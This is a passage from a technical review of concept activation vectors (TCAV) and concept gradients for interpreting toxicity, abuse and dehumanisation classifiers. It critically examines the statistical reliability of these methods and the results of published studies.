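Choosing the concept examples carefully is a better defence. Abraham and colleagues trained each CAV to separate reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that do not, so the CAV for food pointed towards any mention of food, whether praise or criticism. Praise raises the predicted rating and criticism lowers it, so no single estimate of the effect of mentioning food could be right for both. A CAV that separated praise from criticism might have done much better.

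The results therefore count against this version of TCAV but leave open how well the usual version works. A researcher could use the same reviews to settle this, by computing ordinary TCAV scores for "praises the food" and "criticises the food" and checking whether they agree with the average effects of the human edits.

### Variation between runs

TCAV scores also vary because each CAV depends on a random sample of contrast texts. Wenkmann and Garreau measured this variation for images, tables and text. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV (the sum of the variances of its entries) is inversely proportional to the number of random examples.

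In experiments on a BERT classifier of film reviews, 50 CAVs were computed for each of several numbers of examples, N, between 10 and 300, and the process was repeated ten times. At one early layer, the variance of CAVs computed as a difference between averages closely followed 2.42/N. For CAVs from logistic regression, the best-fitting curve was 4.02/N + 0.12, so going from 10 to 100 examples reduced the variance only to about a third of its value.

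The variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off, even while the CAV became more precise. At a slightly later BERT layer, the fitted curve for this variance was 0.329/N + 0.0226, where N is the number of random examples. This gives a standard deviation of 0.24 with 10 examples and 0.15 with 300. More examples could never reduce it below 0.15, so one run might give a score of 0.6 and the next 0.45.

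Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline texts, whose directional derivative is close to zero. Suppose that, out of 100 test texts, 50 have a clearly positive derivative, 30 a clearly negative one, and 20 have almost the same gradient and a derivative near zero. A tiny change in the CAV can flip all 20 signs at once, moving the score between 0.5 and 0.7. A more precise CAV makes these changes smaller, but if the true derivative is zero, any change is enough to flip the sign.

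The variance of an average over independent runs is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so averaging 25 runs reduces a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.03. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs with a modest number of random examples each for a stable TCAV score. For a stable CAV, they recommend using one large sample and the difference between averages.

Their analysis, like the significance test, keeps the concept examples fixed. It also cannot show whether the stable value is correct, because the true effects were unknown.

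### Counting uncertain texts as uncertain

α-TCAV, which replaces the count of positive derivatives with the smooth function Φ, also limits the effect of borderline texts. For a whole class, Schnoor and colleagues first divide each text's derivative by τ(x), the standard deviation of that derivative across CAVs from different samples:

score = (1/m) × Σ Φ(κ × S(x) / τ(x))

Here m is the number of test texts, and κ sets the steepness, as α does in the simpler formula. If κ = 1 and the errors are normally distributed, each term is the probability that the text's true derivative is positive, assuming no prior reason to expect either sign.

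| Text | S(x) | τ(x) | Ordinary count | Smooth value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.58 |

The ordinary TCAV score for these texts is 0.67 and the smooth one is 0.48. Most of the difference comes from text 3, whose derivative is so small compared with its uncertainty that it is almost equally likely to be positive or negative.

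Schnoor and colleagues also dispute the practice of dividing a fixed number of examples among several runs. Each run then has fewer examples and a noisier CAV, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. If a text's derivative is two standard deviations above zero when one CAV uses all the examples, that CAV gives it a positive sign with a probability of 0.98. Dividing the examples among five CAVs lowers the probability for each to 0.81. By the paper's formulas, this division raises the variance for this text from 0.022 to 0.030, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.05 for a text with a true derivative of zero.

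The better choice therefore depends on how many texts are borderline and which examples are scarce. Ordinary comments are easy to collect, so a researcher can give every run a full-sized contrast set and avoid most of the trade-off. Good examples of veiled insults are much harder to find, and dividing them among runs would be wasteful. Schnoor and colleagues' method needs only one CAV, trained on all the examples, and an estimate of its uncertainty. Setting κ to 1/√(s − 1) gives the same average score as s separate runs, with no larger variance if the method's assumptions hold.

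They tested this on photographs of birds, with ten attributes and ten classes. The smooth scores varied less, as predicted, but ranked the concepts in almost the same order as the ordinary ones. Smoothing therefore mainly gives a better idea of how certain a score is.

Even with a smooth score and more examples, a CAV can still point in the wrong direction. Comparing all birds that have an attribute with all birds that lack it partly compares species, because some species have the attribute more often. When Schnoor and colleagues compared birds only within each species and averaged the results, the share of positive derivatives sometimes changed considerably. The error of some smooth scores, measured against this within-species average, grew slightly with more examples because there was less random noise to hide the bias.

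### Disagreement between layers

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes three properties of CAVs that can make a TCAV score misleading. All its experiments use images, but its argument about layers is mathematical and also applies to text classifiers.

They call two CAVs consistent if adding one at an earlier layer has exactly the same effect on the model as adding the other at a later layer. If *a* is the hidden state at the earlier layer and *f* stands for the layers in between, this means

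f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every input. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for a smooth f, this is possible only if f is a linear function plus one that repeats itself with every step of v₁. Neural networks are very unlikely to have this form. For example, many networks contain a step that replaces negative numbers with 0. Adding 1 before this step changes the result by 1 if the number was 2, and by nothing if it was −3. No fixed v₂ can reproduce both effects.

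Inconsistent CAVs can still give the same TCAV score, which depends only on signs. To see how often the scores agree, Nicolson and colleagues checked at each layer whether a concept scored above or below random concepts. Their consistency measure is

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above random − 0.5)|

The score for agreement between layers is 1 if they all agree and 0 if they are evenly split. For a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average score was 0.87. In 14% of cases it was 0.5 or lower, which means at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. For Elements, a synthetic set of coloured shapes, the average was 0.84, and 23% of cases scored 0.5 or lower.

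In one of these cases, the concept "cross" raised the score for a class at one layer and lowered it at the next, although a linear classifier could recognise crosses with over 93% accuracy at every layer. Researchers therefore can't use high accuracy to decide which of two conflicting scores to believe. The conflict isn't necessarily an error, since each layer may encode a different aspect of the concept. But if a paper reports only one layer, readers can't tell whether the scores at other layers agree.

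### Entangled concepts

A CAV is entangled if it also represents a concept other than the one in its name. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with two versions of Elements. In one, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the other, only triangles could be red. They trained a classifier on each version and tested the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant.

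In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores at several layers. In the second, "red" did too. Yet that classifier recognised all 2,374 images with striped triangles in the test set, and it would probably have missed some triangles of other colours if it had relied on red. The high score for "red" more likely arose because its CAV partly pointed towards triangles.

Insult and profanity could become entangled in the same way. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking the cosine similarity between the CAVs of related concepts. A low similarity doesn't rule out entanglement, though, because the similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" was only slightly positive in the version that produced the misleading score.

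The contrast examples can also cause entanglement. In a skin lesion classifier, CAVs for medical features separated their examples from random images with only 50–65% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the random images were replaced with images that lacked the feature, but CAVs with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the opposites had the same contrast images.

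Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs was good enough to interpret, even though many of the TCAV scores in this experiment looked convincing. These scores agreed across layers, and irregular features raised the score for cancer, as a doctor would expect. A researcher who trains CAVs for explicit and implicit abuse against the same friendly messages should expect a similar problem, because both CAVs may mostly represent "not friendly".

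### Dependence on position

A CAV can also represent a concept at one location in an image. When all the example images had stripes on the left, the CAV represented "stripes on the left". This CAV had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles on the left", while the score of the CAV for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from the scores of random concepts.

Nicolson and colleagues showed this mainly for convolutional networks, which preserve the positions of things in a picture, and found only preliminary evidence for image transformers. They did not test text. Something similar could happen with template sentences such as "They are ___", which always put the important word at the end. A simple test would be to vary the word's position in the examples.

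### Deliberate manipulation

A CAV depends on the contrast examples, so whoever chooses them can influence the TCAV score. Suppose a classifier computes toxicity by subtracting the second number in a hidden state from the first, and the concept examples average (2, 1). If the contrast texts average (0, 0), the CAV points along (2, 1), and a step in that direction raises the toxicity score. If the contrast texts average (1, −1) instead, the CAV points along (1, 2), and a step in that direction lowers the toxicity score. The TCAV score drops from 1 to 0 although the classifier and the concept examples are the same.

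Schnoor and others demonstrated an attack of this kind in a separate 2026 paper on CAVs. A company could use it to make a biased classifier look harmless. A researcher can also get a misleading result unintentionally by trying several contrast sets and reporting the one with the clearest score.

### Simple directions as concept detectors

Despite these problems, simple directions can be good at recognising concepts in text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared them with sparse autoencoders on two versions of the decoder Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to describe each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large set, which researchers name afterwards. At detecting whether a text contained a given concept, a direction computed as the difference between two averages was among the best methods, and the sparse autoencoders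 were not competitive.

The comparison favours methods that learn from labelled examples, which sparse autoencoders don't use. It also covers only whether a classifier encodes a concept, not whether the classifier uses it.

### Reading a published TCAV score

These checks help to judge a published score:

1. **Examples:** Look for the concept and contrast texts themselves, and for anything else that separates the two sets, such as topic, length or swear words.
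2. **Accuracy of the CAV:** If a linear classifier can barely separate new concept texts from contrast texts, disregard the score.
3. **Random concepts:** Compare the score with the scores of random concepts at the same layer, because these are not always close to 0.5.
4. **Runs:** A score from a single run is weak evidence. Look for the number of runs and the standard deviation between them.
5. **Layers:** Check whether the paper reports several layers, and whether they agree on the direction of the effect.
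6. **Related concepts:** A score for insult means little without one for profanity and a test with texts in which the two do not occur together.
7. **Edited texts:** The best support is a set of texts in which people changed only the concept, with the classifier's output before and after.

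## Insult, implicit abuse and negative sentiment in abuse classifiers

In three studies, two from 2022 and one from 2023, researchers at the National Research Council Canada used TCAV to test abuse classifiers built on RoBERTa for explicit and implicit abuse, negative sentiment and negative emotion. All three used only the final [CLS] representation, so they show which concepts a label depends on at that point, but not which layer first makes a concept readable.

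### A label called "insult" and a concept of insult

Some toxicity classifiers have several outputs, including an "insult" score that they learn from comments annotators marked as insulting. A concept of insult inside the model would be a direction or pattern in the hidden states that separates insulting texts from others.

A classifier's labels need not match the concepts its layers encode. A classifier whose only labels are "toxic" and "not toxic" may still encode insult, and its toxicity score may depend on that concept. A classifier with an insult label may respond mostly to swear words and encode nothing that covers veiled insults. TCAV relates a label to a concept, so a TCAV result needs to name both. For example, "the insult label scored 0.89 for profanity" means that the score for the label "insult" usually rose when the hidden state moved towards the concept of profanity.

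### Explicit and implicit anti-Asian abuse

Nejadgholi and colleagues, in a 2022 study of implicit abuse, asked whether classifiers trained on older data would recognise the anti-Asian abuse that appeared with the COVID-19 pandemic. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on four datasets and named each classifier after its dataset. The Wiki and Founta datasets contain general abuse from before the pandemic, while EA (East-Asian Prejudice) and CH (COVID-HATE) contain tweets from the pandemic.

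They labelled abusive pandemic tweets as explicit if a reader could recognise the abuse without knowing about the pandemic, and as implicit otherwise. In CH, 85% of the abusive tweets were explicit, compared with 8% in the part of EA they labelled. The table shows how well each classifier found abuse in the two pandemic datasets.

| Classifier | Training texts | F1 on EA (mostly implicit) | F1 on CH (mostly explicit) |
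|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 43,737 Wikipedia comments | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Founta | 62,103 tweets | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| EA | 16,000 tweets | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| CH | 2,319 tweets | 0.62 | not tested |

The Wiki classifier found 78% of the abusive tweets in CH but only 21% of those in EA. One tweet it missed was "the chinavirus is a biological attack initiated by china".

In the TCAV test, neutral tweets about COVID-19 and random tweets both had a mean score of 0.00 for every classifier.

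| Classifier | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit abuse from EA | Implicit abuse from CH | General hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Founta | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| EA | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| CH | not tested | 0.35 | not tested | 0.21 |

The fairest comparison for the Wiki classifier is between its scores of 0.96 for explicit abuse and 0.32 for implicit abuse, because the two sets of examples differ little in source or topic. All the implicit examples behind the 0.32 come from CH, as do 86 of the 100 explicit examples. The score of 0.00 comes from EA tweets, which may differ from the explicit examples in ways other than explicitness.

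Nejadgholi and colleagues do not count 0.32 as significantly different from the random concept, although the usual t-test, with 1,000 CAVs per concept and a standard deviation of 0.44, gives a t of about 23. Their test must have been stricter, so 0.32 is better read as a weak and unstable response than as no response. About a third of the CAVs pointed in a direction that raised the toxicity score.

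These scores are not independent of the F1 scores, because when the classifier's head is nearly linear, a score from an averaged CAV mainly reflects how highly the classifier scores the concept examples. The Wiki classifier's score of 0.00 therefore confirms that it rates veiled tweets as harmless, but its layers may still encode something about them.

The CH classifier doesn't fit Nejadgholi and colleagues' explanation. They conclude from its score of 0.35 that it is not sensitive to implicit abuse, yet it found 66% of the abusive tweets in EA, where nearly all the abuse is implicit. Shared vocabulary could explain how it found them. EA and CH share 50 of the 100 most frequent words in each dataset's abusive texts, including "wuhanvirus" and "chinavirus". EA and Wiki share only 15, all ordinary words such as "people" and "good".

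A classifier trained mostly on explicit abuse from the pandemic could therefore find much of the implicit abuse by its hashtags. The Wiki classifier may have lacked knowledge of new words as much as the ability to infer an unstated meaning. The labelling rule doesn't distinguish these two problems, because it counts a tweet as implicit whenever the reader needs to know about the pandemic.

### The degree of explicitness

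The same study introduced the degree of explicitness, a score for single texts. It is the mean TCAV score over many CAVs, each of which is the average of the [CLS] representations of the new text and a different pair of explicitly abusive tweets. The score should be close to 1 for openly abusive texts and lower for veiled ones.

When the classifier head is nearly linear, each text contributes a fixed amount to the directional derivative. If two explicit tweets contribute 3 each and the new text is an open insult that also contributes 3, the average is 3 and the TCAV score is 1. If the new text is instead a veiled remark that contributes −8, the average is (3 + 3 − 8) / 3 = −0.67 and the score is 0. If the same remark is combined with two explicit tweets that contribute 5 and 4, the average is 0.33 and the score is 1. The degree of explicitness is then the share of pairs for which the average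 is positive.

For the Wiki and Founta classifiers, this score separated explicit from implicit abuse better than the classifier's confidence did. Confidence was distributed similarly for both kinds, probably because a classifier can label an implicitly abusive tweet harmless with as much confidence as it labels an open insult toxic.

However, the worked example suggests that the degree of explicitness may be little more than the toxicity score in another form. The classifiers' errors also suggest this. They missed abusive texts with a low degree of explicitness and wrongly flagged harmless texts with a high degree, but classified the others correctly. Sorting the texts by toxicity score would give the same pattern. Comparing the new measure with that simpler ranking would show whether it adds anything.

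Nejadgholi and colleagues used the measure to choose new training examples. They added the EA training tweets with the lowest values, along with their human labels, to the Wiki data and retrained the classifier. They did the same with the tweets on which the classifier was least confident, and with the whole EA training set. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Added to the Wiki training data | F1 on EA | F1 on CH | F1 on Wiki |
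|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 least explicit tweets | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 least confident tweets | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| all 16,000 tweets | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Choosing tweets by confidence already doubled the F1 score on EA, so most of the gain came from adding any labelled pandemic tweets. Choosing them by explicitness added another 0.07 and preserved performance on Wikipedia comments. The advantage on EA depends on how many tweets are added, since the two methods did about equally well with 5,000. The researchers also picked the best number using the EA test set, which slightly inflates both results.

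Retraining corrected the classifier's errors on tweets such as "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus". The classifier may have learned to recognise the insinuation, or just to associate the word "wuhanvirus" with abuse. Finding out which would require testing it on harmless tweets that use the word, for instance to criticise it.

### Training a classifier towards a concept

Garg, Kavuri and colleagues (2024), in *KTCR*, used the degree of explicitness as the starting point for a training method. KTCR stands for "Knowledge Transfer-driven Concept Refinement". It trains a classifier to become more sensitive to implicit hate, in three steps:

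1. The researcher selects the least explicit tweets from EA. The hateful ones become the concept examples and the others the contrast examples.
2. A larger model, the teacher, trains on such tweets. A small network translates the teacher's [CLS] representations into the space of the classifier, or student, and a linear classifier supplies a CAV for implicit hate.
3. The student trains on its usual data with an additional term in its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. This term, the concept loss, depends on the angle between the CAV and a gradient in the student.

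The gradient in the third step belongs to a measure of how far a text's hidden state lies from the typical hidden states of its class. The paper defines the concept loss as

L(concept) = |cos(gradient, CAV)|

The cosine is 0 for directions at right angles, so reducing this loss would turn the gradient away from the concept and make the student *less* sensitive to implicit hate. To get the intended effect, training has to reduce 1 − L(concept). The paper mentions this form in one place, but its formula for the total loss adds L(concept) itself, so it is unclear which form the training used.

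The main result is a rise in F1 on EA from 0.27 to between 0.61 and 0.72, depending on the set-up, but these figures probably aren't comparable. Garg and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful class and the other class. They took the 0.27 baseline from the Canadian study, where it is the F1 score for the abusive class alone, as that study's precision of 0.39 and recall of 0.21 confirm.

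The EA test set has 2,800 tweets, 19% of them abusive. From these numbers, the baseline's F1 for the non-abusive class works out at about 0.88, and its macro F1 at about 0.57. If the KTCR figures are macro scores, as stated, KTCR raises the score only from 0.57 to 0.61 or 0.72, a much smaller improvement than it appears. The classifier with 3,000 added tweets, whose F1 for the abusive class was 0.61, would have a macro F1 of roughly 0.75, higher than any version of KTCR.

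The AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random abusive text higher than a random harmless one, does not have this problem. The AUC on EA was 0.64 for the original Wiki classifier and 0.81 after adding 3,000 tweets. KTCR reached 0.68 when the student itself never trained on pandemic tweets, and 0.81 to 0.91 when it did. The best KTCR result is a real gain over adding tweets alone. However, for one set-up the paper reports an F1 of 0.72 and an AUC of 0.81 in its text, but 0.61 and 0.84 in its table.

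Garg and colleagues also examined 112 hateful tweets that the baseline missed and KTCR caught. One reports a lockdown and a rising death toll, and only hashtags such as #ChinaVirus mark it as hostile. Here too, a classifier could catch the tweet by learning the hashtags. The count of 112 excludes any new errors that KTCR introduced.

### Negative sentiment and profanity

In their other 2022 study, Nejadgholi and colleagues tested a public toxicity classifier from the company Unitary. Its developers had trained it on 1.8 million news-site comments labeled for general toxicity and for subtypes such as insult and threat. The researchers filled the template "They are ___." with words expressing five levels of sentiment, and with swear words to test for profanity.

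They then checked the TCAV scores without access to the model's layers, by adding the template sentences to random tweets and measuring how much the probability of each label rose. The table shows both results.

| Label | TCAV, very negative | TCAV, negative | TCAV, profanity | Rise in probability, very negative | Rise in probability, profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
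| Insult | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Obscene | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Sexually explicit | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Identity attack | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Threat | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neutral and positive words scored 0 for every label, so the template does not raise the scores. The added sentences raised the probability by at least 0.09 wherever the TCAV score was high, and by no more than 0.03 elsewhere. The check is therefore some of the better evidence for TCAV on text, although its edited texts, unlike CEBaB's, were not written by people.

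Swear words raise the "obscene" score but very negative adjectives do not, while both raise the "insult" score about equally. The "identity attack" score of 0.01 is reasonable because "They are" followed by a swear word doesn't mention a social group.

A further test indicates that the "insult" scores depend on whether unpleasant words apply to people, which is part of what makes an insult, and not just on the words themselves. Negative words raised "toxicity" and "insult" as expected when the subject of the sentence was "These people", but no level of sentiment had an effect on the classifier when the subject was "These things". The test does not cover insults without unpleasant words.

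Nejadgholi and colleagues also argue that TCAV detects whether a concept is coherent. They compared a set of mixed very negative and very positive sentences with the set of ordinary negative sentences. Adding sentences from either set to tweets raised the probability of "toxicity" by about the same amount (0.11 and 0.12), but the TCAV score was 0.01 for the mixed set and 0.47 for the negative set.

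A simpler explanation for this difference is that a CAV averages very negative and very positive sentences into one vector, where positive words can cancel out negative ones. This hardly happens with the probability of toxicity, because positive words can hardly lower a probability that is already near zero. Very negative sentences raise it by 0.22 on average and very positive ones lower it by 0.01, so a set with half of each should raise it by about 0.11, as observed. The low TCAV score therefore doesn't require the classifier to have learned one concept and not the other.

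### Praise for some groups

The researchers next replaced "They" with the names of seven groups: women, gay people, trans people, Muslims, immigrants, Black people and disabled people. If the classifier treated the groups alike, negative words should raise "toxicity" and "insult" for all of them, and neutral or positive words should not raise either for any group.

This pattern held only for women. For most of the other groups, even neutral words made both labels more likely. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, the scores stayed high even with very positive words. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that a sentence such as "Black people are wonderful" would make a text more likely to receive the labels "toxicity", "identity attack" and "insult".

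The classifier made the opposite error with disabled people. Even very negative words about them did not raise "toxicity" or "insult", so it might overlook open abuse of this group. Some associations were specific to one group. Negative words about Muslims had some effect on "threat", and any statement about gay people raised "sexually explicit".

Unitary trained the classifier to reduce false alarms on comments that mention such groups, and it did well on a standard measure of this bias. The TCAV results suggest that a good average on that measure can hide large differences between groups. They cover only one sentence structure, though, and a longer comment may give the classifier enough context to correct the error.

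The results also give a reason to interpret high "insult" scores carefully. If praise for a group raises the score, the score depends partly on the group's name, which is unrelated to the concept of insult.

### Over-reliance on negative emotion

A concept can be relevant to a label and still influence the classifier too much. "They are disgusting" is often abusive, but "You have to stop calling them disgusting" defends the group. In 2023, Nejadgholi and colleagues examined how far three public classifiers treat a negative description of a group as enough to make a text abusive, whatever the context. The classifiers, Civil, Jigsaw and TweetEval, are named after their training data.

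The 280 test sentences come from HateCheck, a collection that Röttger and others published in 2021. Half describe a protected group in very negative terms, and the other half object to such a description. A classifier that responds only to negative words will give both halves a high score.

To avoid choosing a cut-off for "abusive", they measured accuracy at every possible cut-off from 0 to 1. Their measure of over-reliance is

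over-reliance = 1 − average accuracy over all cut-offs

For two halves of equal size, this simplifies to

over-reliance = (1 − (average probability for hateful sentences − average probability for the others)) / 2

If the hateful sentences receive an average probability of 0.95 and the others 0.75, the result is (1 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.40. A perfect classifier scores 0, and one that gives both halves the same average probability scores 0.5.

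They then ran TCAV with template sentences that describe protected groups using words of anger and disgust. They computed the usual TCAV score and also a magnitude score, which depends on how strongly the concept raises the class score.

| Classifier | Over-reliance on HateCheck | TCAV score | Magnitude score | Magnitude score, random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
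| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

TweetEval gave the two kinds of sentence the same average probability. Even Jigsaw, the best of the three, gave the hateful ones only 0.20 more. The usual TCAV score is 1 for both Jigsaw and TweetEval, but the magnitude score singles out TweetEval.

With only three classifiers, agreement on which is worst is weak support for the new score. A second experiment allows a closer check, using groups without special protection, such as teachers and football players, and separate word lists for four emotions. The researchers wrote the test sentences themselves. The table gives over-reliance first and the magnitude score second.

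| Emotion | Civil | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.36 / 0.20 |
| Anger | 0.35 / 0.02 | 0.28 / 0.05 | 0.36 / 0.17 |
| Sadness | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.11 |
| Fear | 0.25 / 0.01 | 0.22 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.13 |

TweetEval again ranks last on both measures for every emotion. Civil always has a lower magnitude score than Jigsaw but higher over-reliance. In both Civil and Jigsaw, disgust has the highest magnitude score of all the emotions but the lowest over-reliance.

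The test sentences may be part of the reason. In HateCheck, "disgusting" can occur in both a hateful sentence and one that rejects it, so only the context separates them. In the new sentences, the abusive and harmless versions use different words. Groups are "abhorrent" in the abusive version and "infuriated" by an injustice in the harmless one. A classifier can tell these apart by the word alone, so responding strongly to words of disgust helps it.

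The magnitude score can therefore identify a classifier that responds unusually strongly to a concept, but it does not measure whether the classifier ignores context. Nejadgholi and colleagues present the score as a substitute for test sentences when none are available, but testing the classifier on sentences like those in HateCheck is still necessary.

### Concept gradients

A CAV is a single direction, but profane and veiled insults may need different directions. *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this restriction by using the concept gradient, which Bai and others introduced in 2023. This method replaces the CAV with a second network that predicts the concept.

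Let f be the toxicity score as a function of the hidden state x, and g the score that the second network gives for insult. The concept gradient is

CG(x) = (∇g(x) · ∇f(x)) / |∇g(x)|²

The vertical bars stand for the length of the gradient. Suppose ∇f is (2, 1) and ∇g is (1, 1) for some comment. The concept gradient is then (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5, so moving the hidden state in the direction (1, 1) until the insult score rises by 1 raises the toxicity score by 1.5. When g is nonlinear, ∇g can point in different directions for a profane insult and a veiled one.

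Garg and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 36,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset to recognise toxicity. Their concepts were the dataset's subtype labels: obscene, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit. To build the concept network, they copied the toxicity classifier and retrained only the last layer. It predicted the subtypes with an average accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 81.8% for a linear classifier.

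They take this gap as evidence that the concepts are not linear. However, a retrained transformer layer is a powerful probe, so part of the gap may come from what the layer learned during retraining.

Using labels as concepts also limits what the results can show. A comment counted as an insult if even one annotator marked it as one, but as toxic only if about half marked it as toxic. As a result, 17,741 of the comments were insults and 18,000 were toxic. Because the two categories are so large and closely related, a network trained to predict "insult" may learn much the same as one trained to predict "toxic", in which case a strong link between their gradients would be expected.

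To test whether too much influence from a concept leads to errors, Garg and colleagues averaged the concept gradients separately for comments that the classifier got right and wrong. The paper describes an average of absolute values, but some of the published figures are negative, so they must be ordinary averages. The average insult gradient was −0.116 for harmless comments that the classifier got right and −0.038 for those it got wrong. For toxic comments, the averages were 0.091 and 0.066, respectively. The signs make sense if each figure refers to the score for the comment's true class.

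These figures do not support the idea that over-reliance causes the errors. For harmless comments, all five concepts had a weaker influence when the classifier was wrong. For toxic comments, only obscenity and threat had a stronger influence when it was wrong. Also, 161 of the 232 errors were toxic comments that the classifier missed, whereas too strong a reaction to toxic concepts would produce false alarms.

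The paper also compares concept gradients with ordinary CAVs. The two mostly agree in sign, but for misclassified harmless comments, the CAV results for "obscene" and "sexually explicit" were positive and the concept gradients were negative. Garg and colleagues attribute this to the CAV's assumption of a single direction. That explanation is possible, but only 71 comments were in this group, and no independent measurement shows which method was right.

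In a last experiment, Garg and colleagues tried to make a classifier depend less on particular words. A language model listed words that might have caused the errors and wrote 1,000 toxic sentences without them, such as "I've seen better work from a kindergartener." The researchers added these sentences to a training set of 4,000 comments and tested the resulting classifier on 200 other comments. False alarms rose from 9 to 15, missed toxic comments stayed at 9, and F1 fell from 91.0% to 88.0%.

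A difference of six comments may be due to chance. The new sentences also raised the share of toxic texts in the training data from 50% to 60%, which could make a classifier more likely to label any text toxic. Adding an equal number of harmless sentences would have prevented this effect.

### TCAV at several layers

Like the Canadian studies, the experiments with concept gradients used only the classification token at the end of the network. Marmello (2025), in *Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, applied TCAV to several layers of two RoBERTa-based text classifiers, neither of which concerns abuse. One identifies the programming language of a piece of code, and the other sorts web requests by type of attack.

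Marmello computed CAVs for general concepts, such as comments in code, and for concepts tied to one class, such as PHP function declarations. Because texts differ in length, he tried three versions of the method that respectively cut, padded and averaged the token sequences.

Marmello found no clear rise or fall with depth for any concept, unlike Kim and colleagues, who studied image classifiers. The score for PHP functions was close to 1 for the class "PHP" at every layer, but he notes that this CAV may simply separate PHP code from all other code. The equivalent concept for a type of web attack had no particular effect on the class for that attack.

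Most of the CAVs also failed the significance test, for which he used a strict threshold of 0.0001. Only some from the averaging version passed, and their scores varied most from run to run. He then checked which tokens those CAVs responded to, and in the lower layers the tokens were mostly unrelated to the concept. At layer 4, none of the five tokens that the "comment" CAV responded to most strongly came from a comment, and a word that did come from one had a negative value.

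Marmello concludes that TCAV is poorly suited to language. His results are stronger evidence against these particular CAVs than against using TCAV on language, because a concept may fail the test when the classifier doesn't use it. The web-request classifier also performed badly on new data and may have learned few of the concepts a person would expect. Still, a flat score across layers, as with PHP functions, doesn't show where a concept emerges.

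## Testing a classifier for dehumanisation

Dehumanisation means presenting people as less than human. Unlike most insults, it does not need an unpleasant word about a person. Saying that immigrants are "pouring into" a country likens them to water, and calling them a cheap source of labour likens them to goods. Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, count both among seven dehumanising metaphors in American tweets about immigration. They note that phrases such as "waves of immigration" are so common that people can use them without noticing, and that even authors who favour immigration do so.

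Dehumanisation also has several parts, which may have no words in common. A writer can compare people to rats or claim that they can't think for themselves. TCAV needs concept examples with a common theme, so a set that mixes all the parts may not give a useful CAV.

### The components and their measures

In *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) took five components of dehumanisation from social psychology, mainly from a 2006 review by Nick Haslam: negative evaluation, denial of agency, moral disgust, likening people to non-humans, and psychological distance. They measured the first four in *New York Times* articles about LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015.

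Several of their measures use fixed word vectors like those of fastText, in which words that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers. They asked people to rate 120 paragraphs for each component, taken from the two extremes of each vector measure.

| Component | Measure | Did the ratings agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative evaluation | pleasantness of the words in the paragraph, and of the 500 words closest to the group's name; attitude implied by the verb | yes |
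| Denial of agency | share of verbs that give the group control ("search", not "wait"); power suggested by the 500 closest words | no |
| Moral disgust | closeness of the group's name to words such as "sin" and "pervert" | yes |
| Likening to non-humans | closeness of the group's name to words for vermin | yes |
| Psychological distance | none | – |

The vector measure of agency may have failed because it relies on ratings of power over others, whereas agency means control over oneself. The two agency measures also moved in opposite directions over the years. For psychological distance, Mendelsohn and colleagues only suggested that later work could look for "the gays" instead of "gays", because "the" sets the group apart from the speaker.

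The other measures can also reflect things other than dehumanisation. The disgust list contains words for disease, so the association between LGBTQ people and disgust probably weakened around 1990 partly because the newspaper wrote less about AIDS. *A Computational Analysis of the Dehumanisation of Migrants from Syria and Ukraine* (Caporusso, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to Slovene news and left out disease words because of Covid-19.

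Mendelsohn and colleagues removed the group names before scoring paragraphs, because otherwise any mention of the group would have looked negative. On the pleasantness scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on people's ratings, "person" scores 0.646 and "gay" scores 0.388.

The measures also count reports of hostility as hostility. After Matthew Shepard, a gay student, was murdered in 1998, the words closest to "gay" became unusually unpleasant, although many of the articles were only reporting the crime. A classifier could make the same mistakes about disease, group names and reported abuse, so a test has to check for them.

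### A dataset and its detection scores

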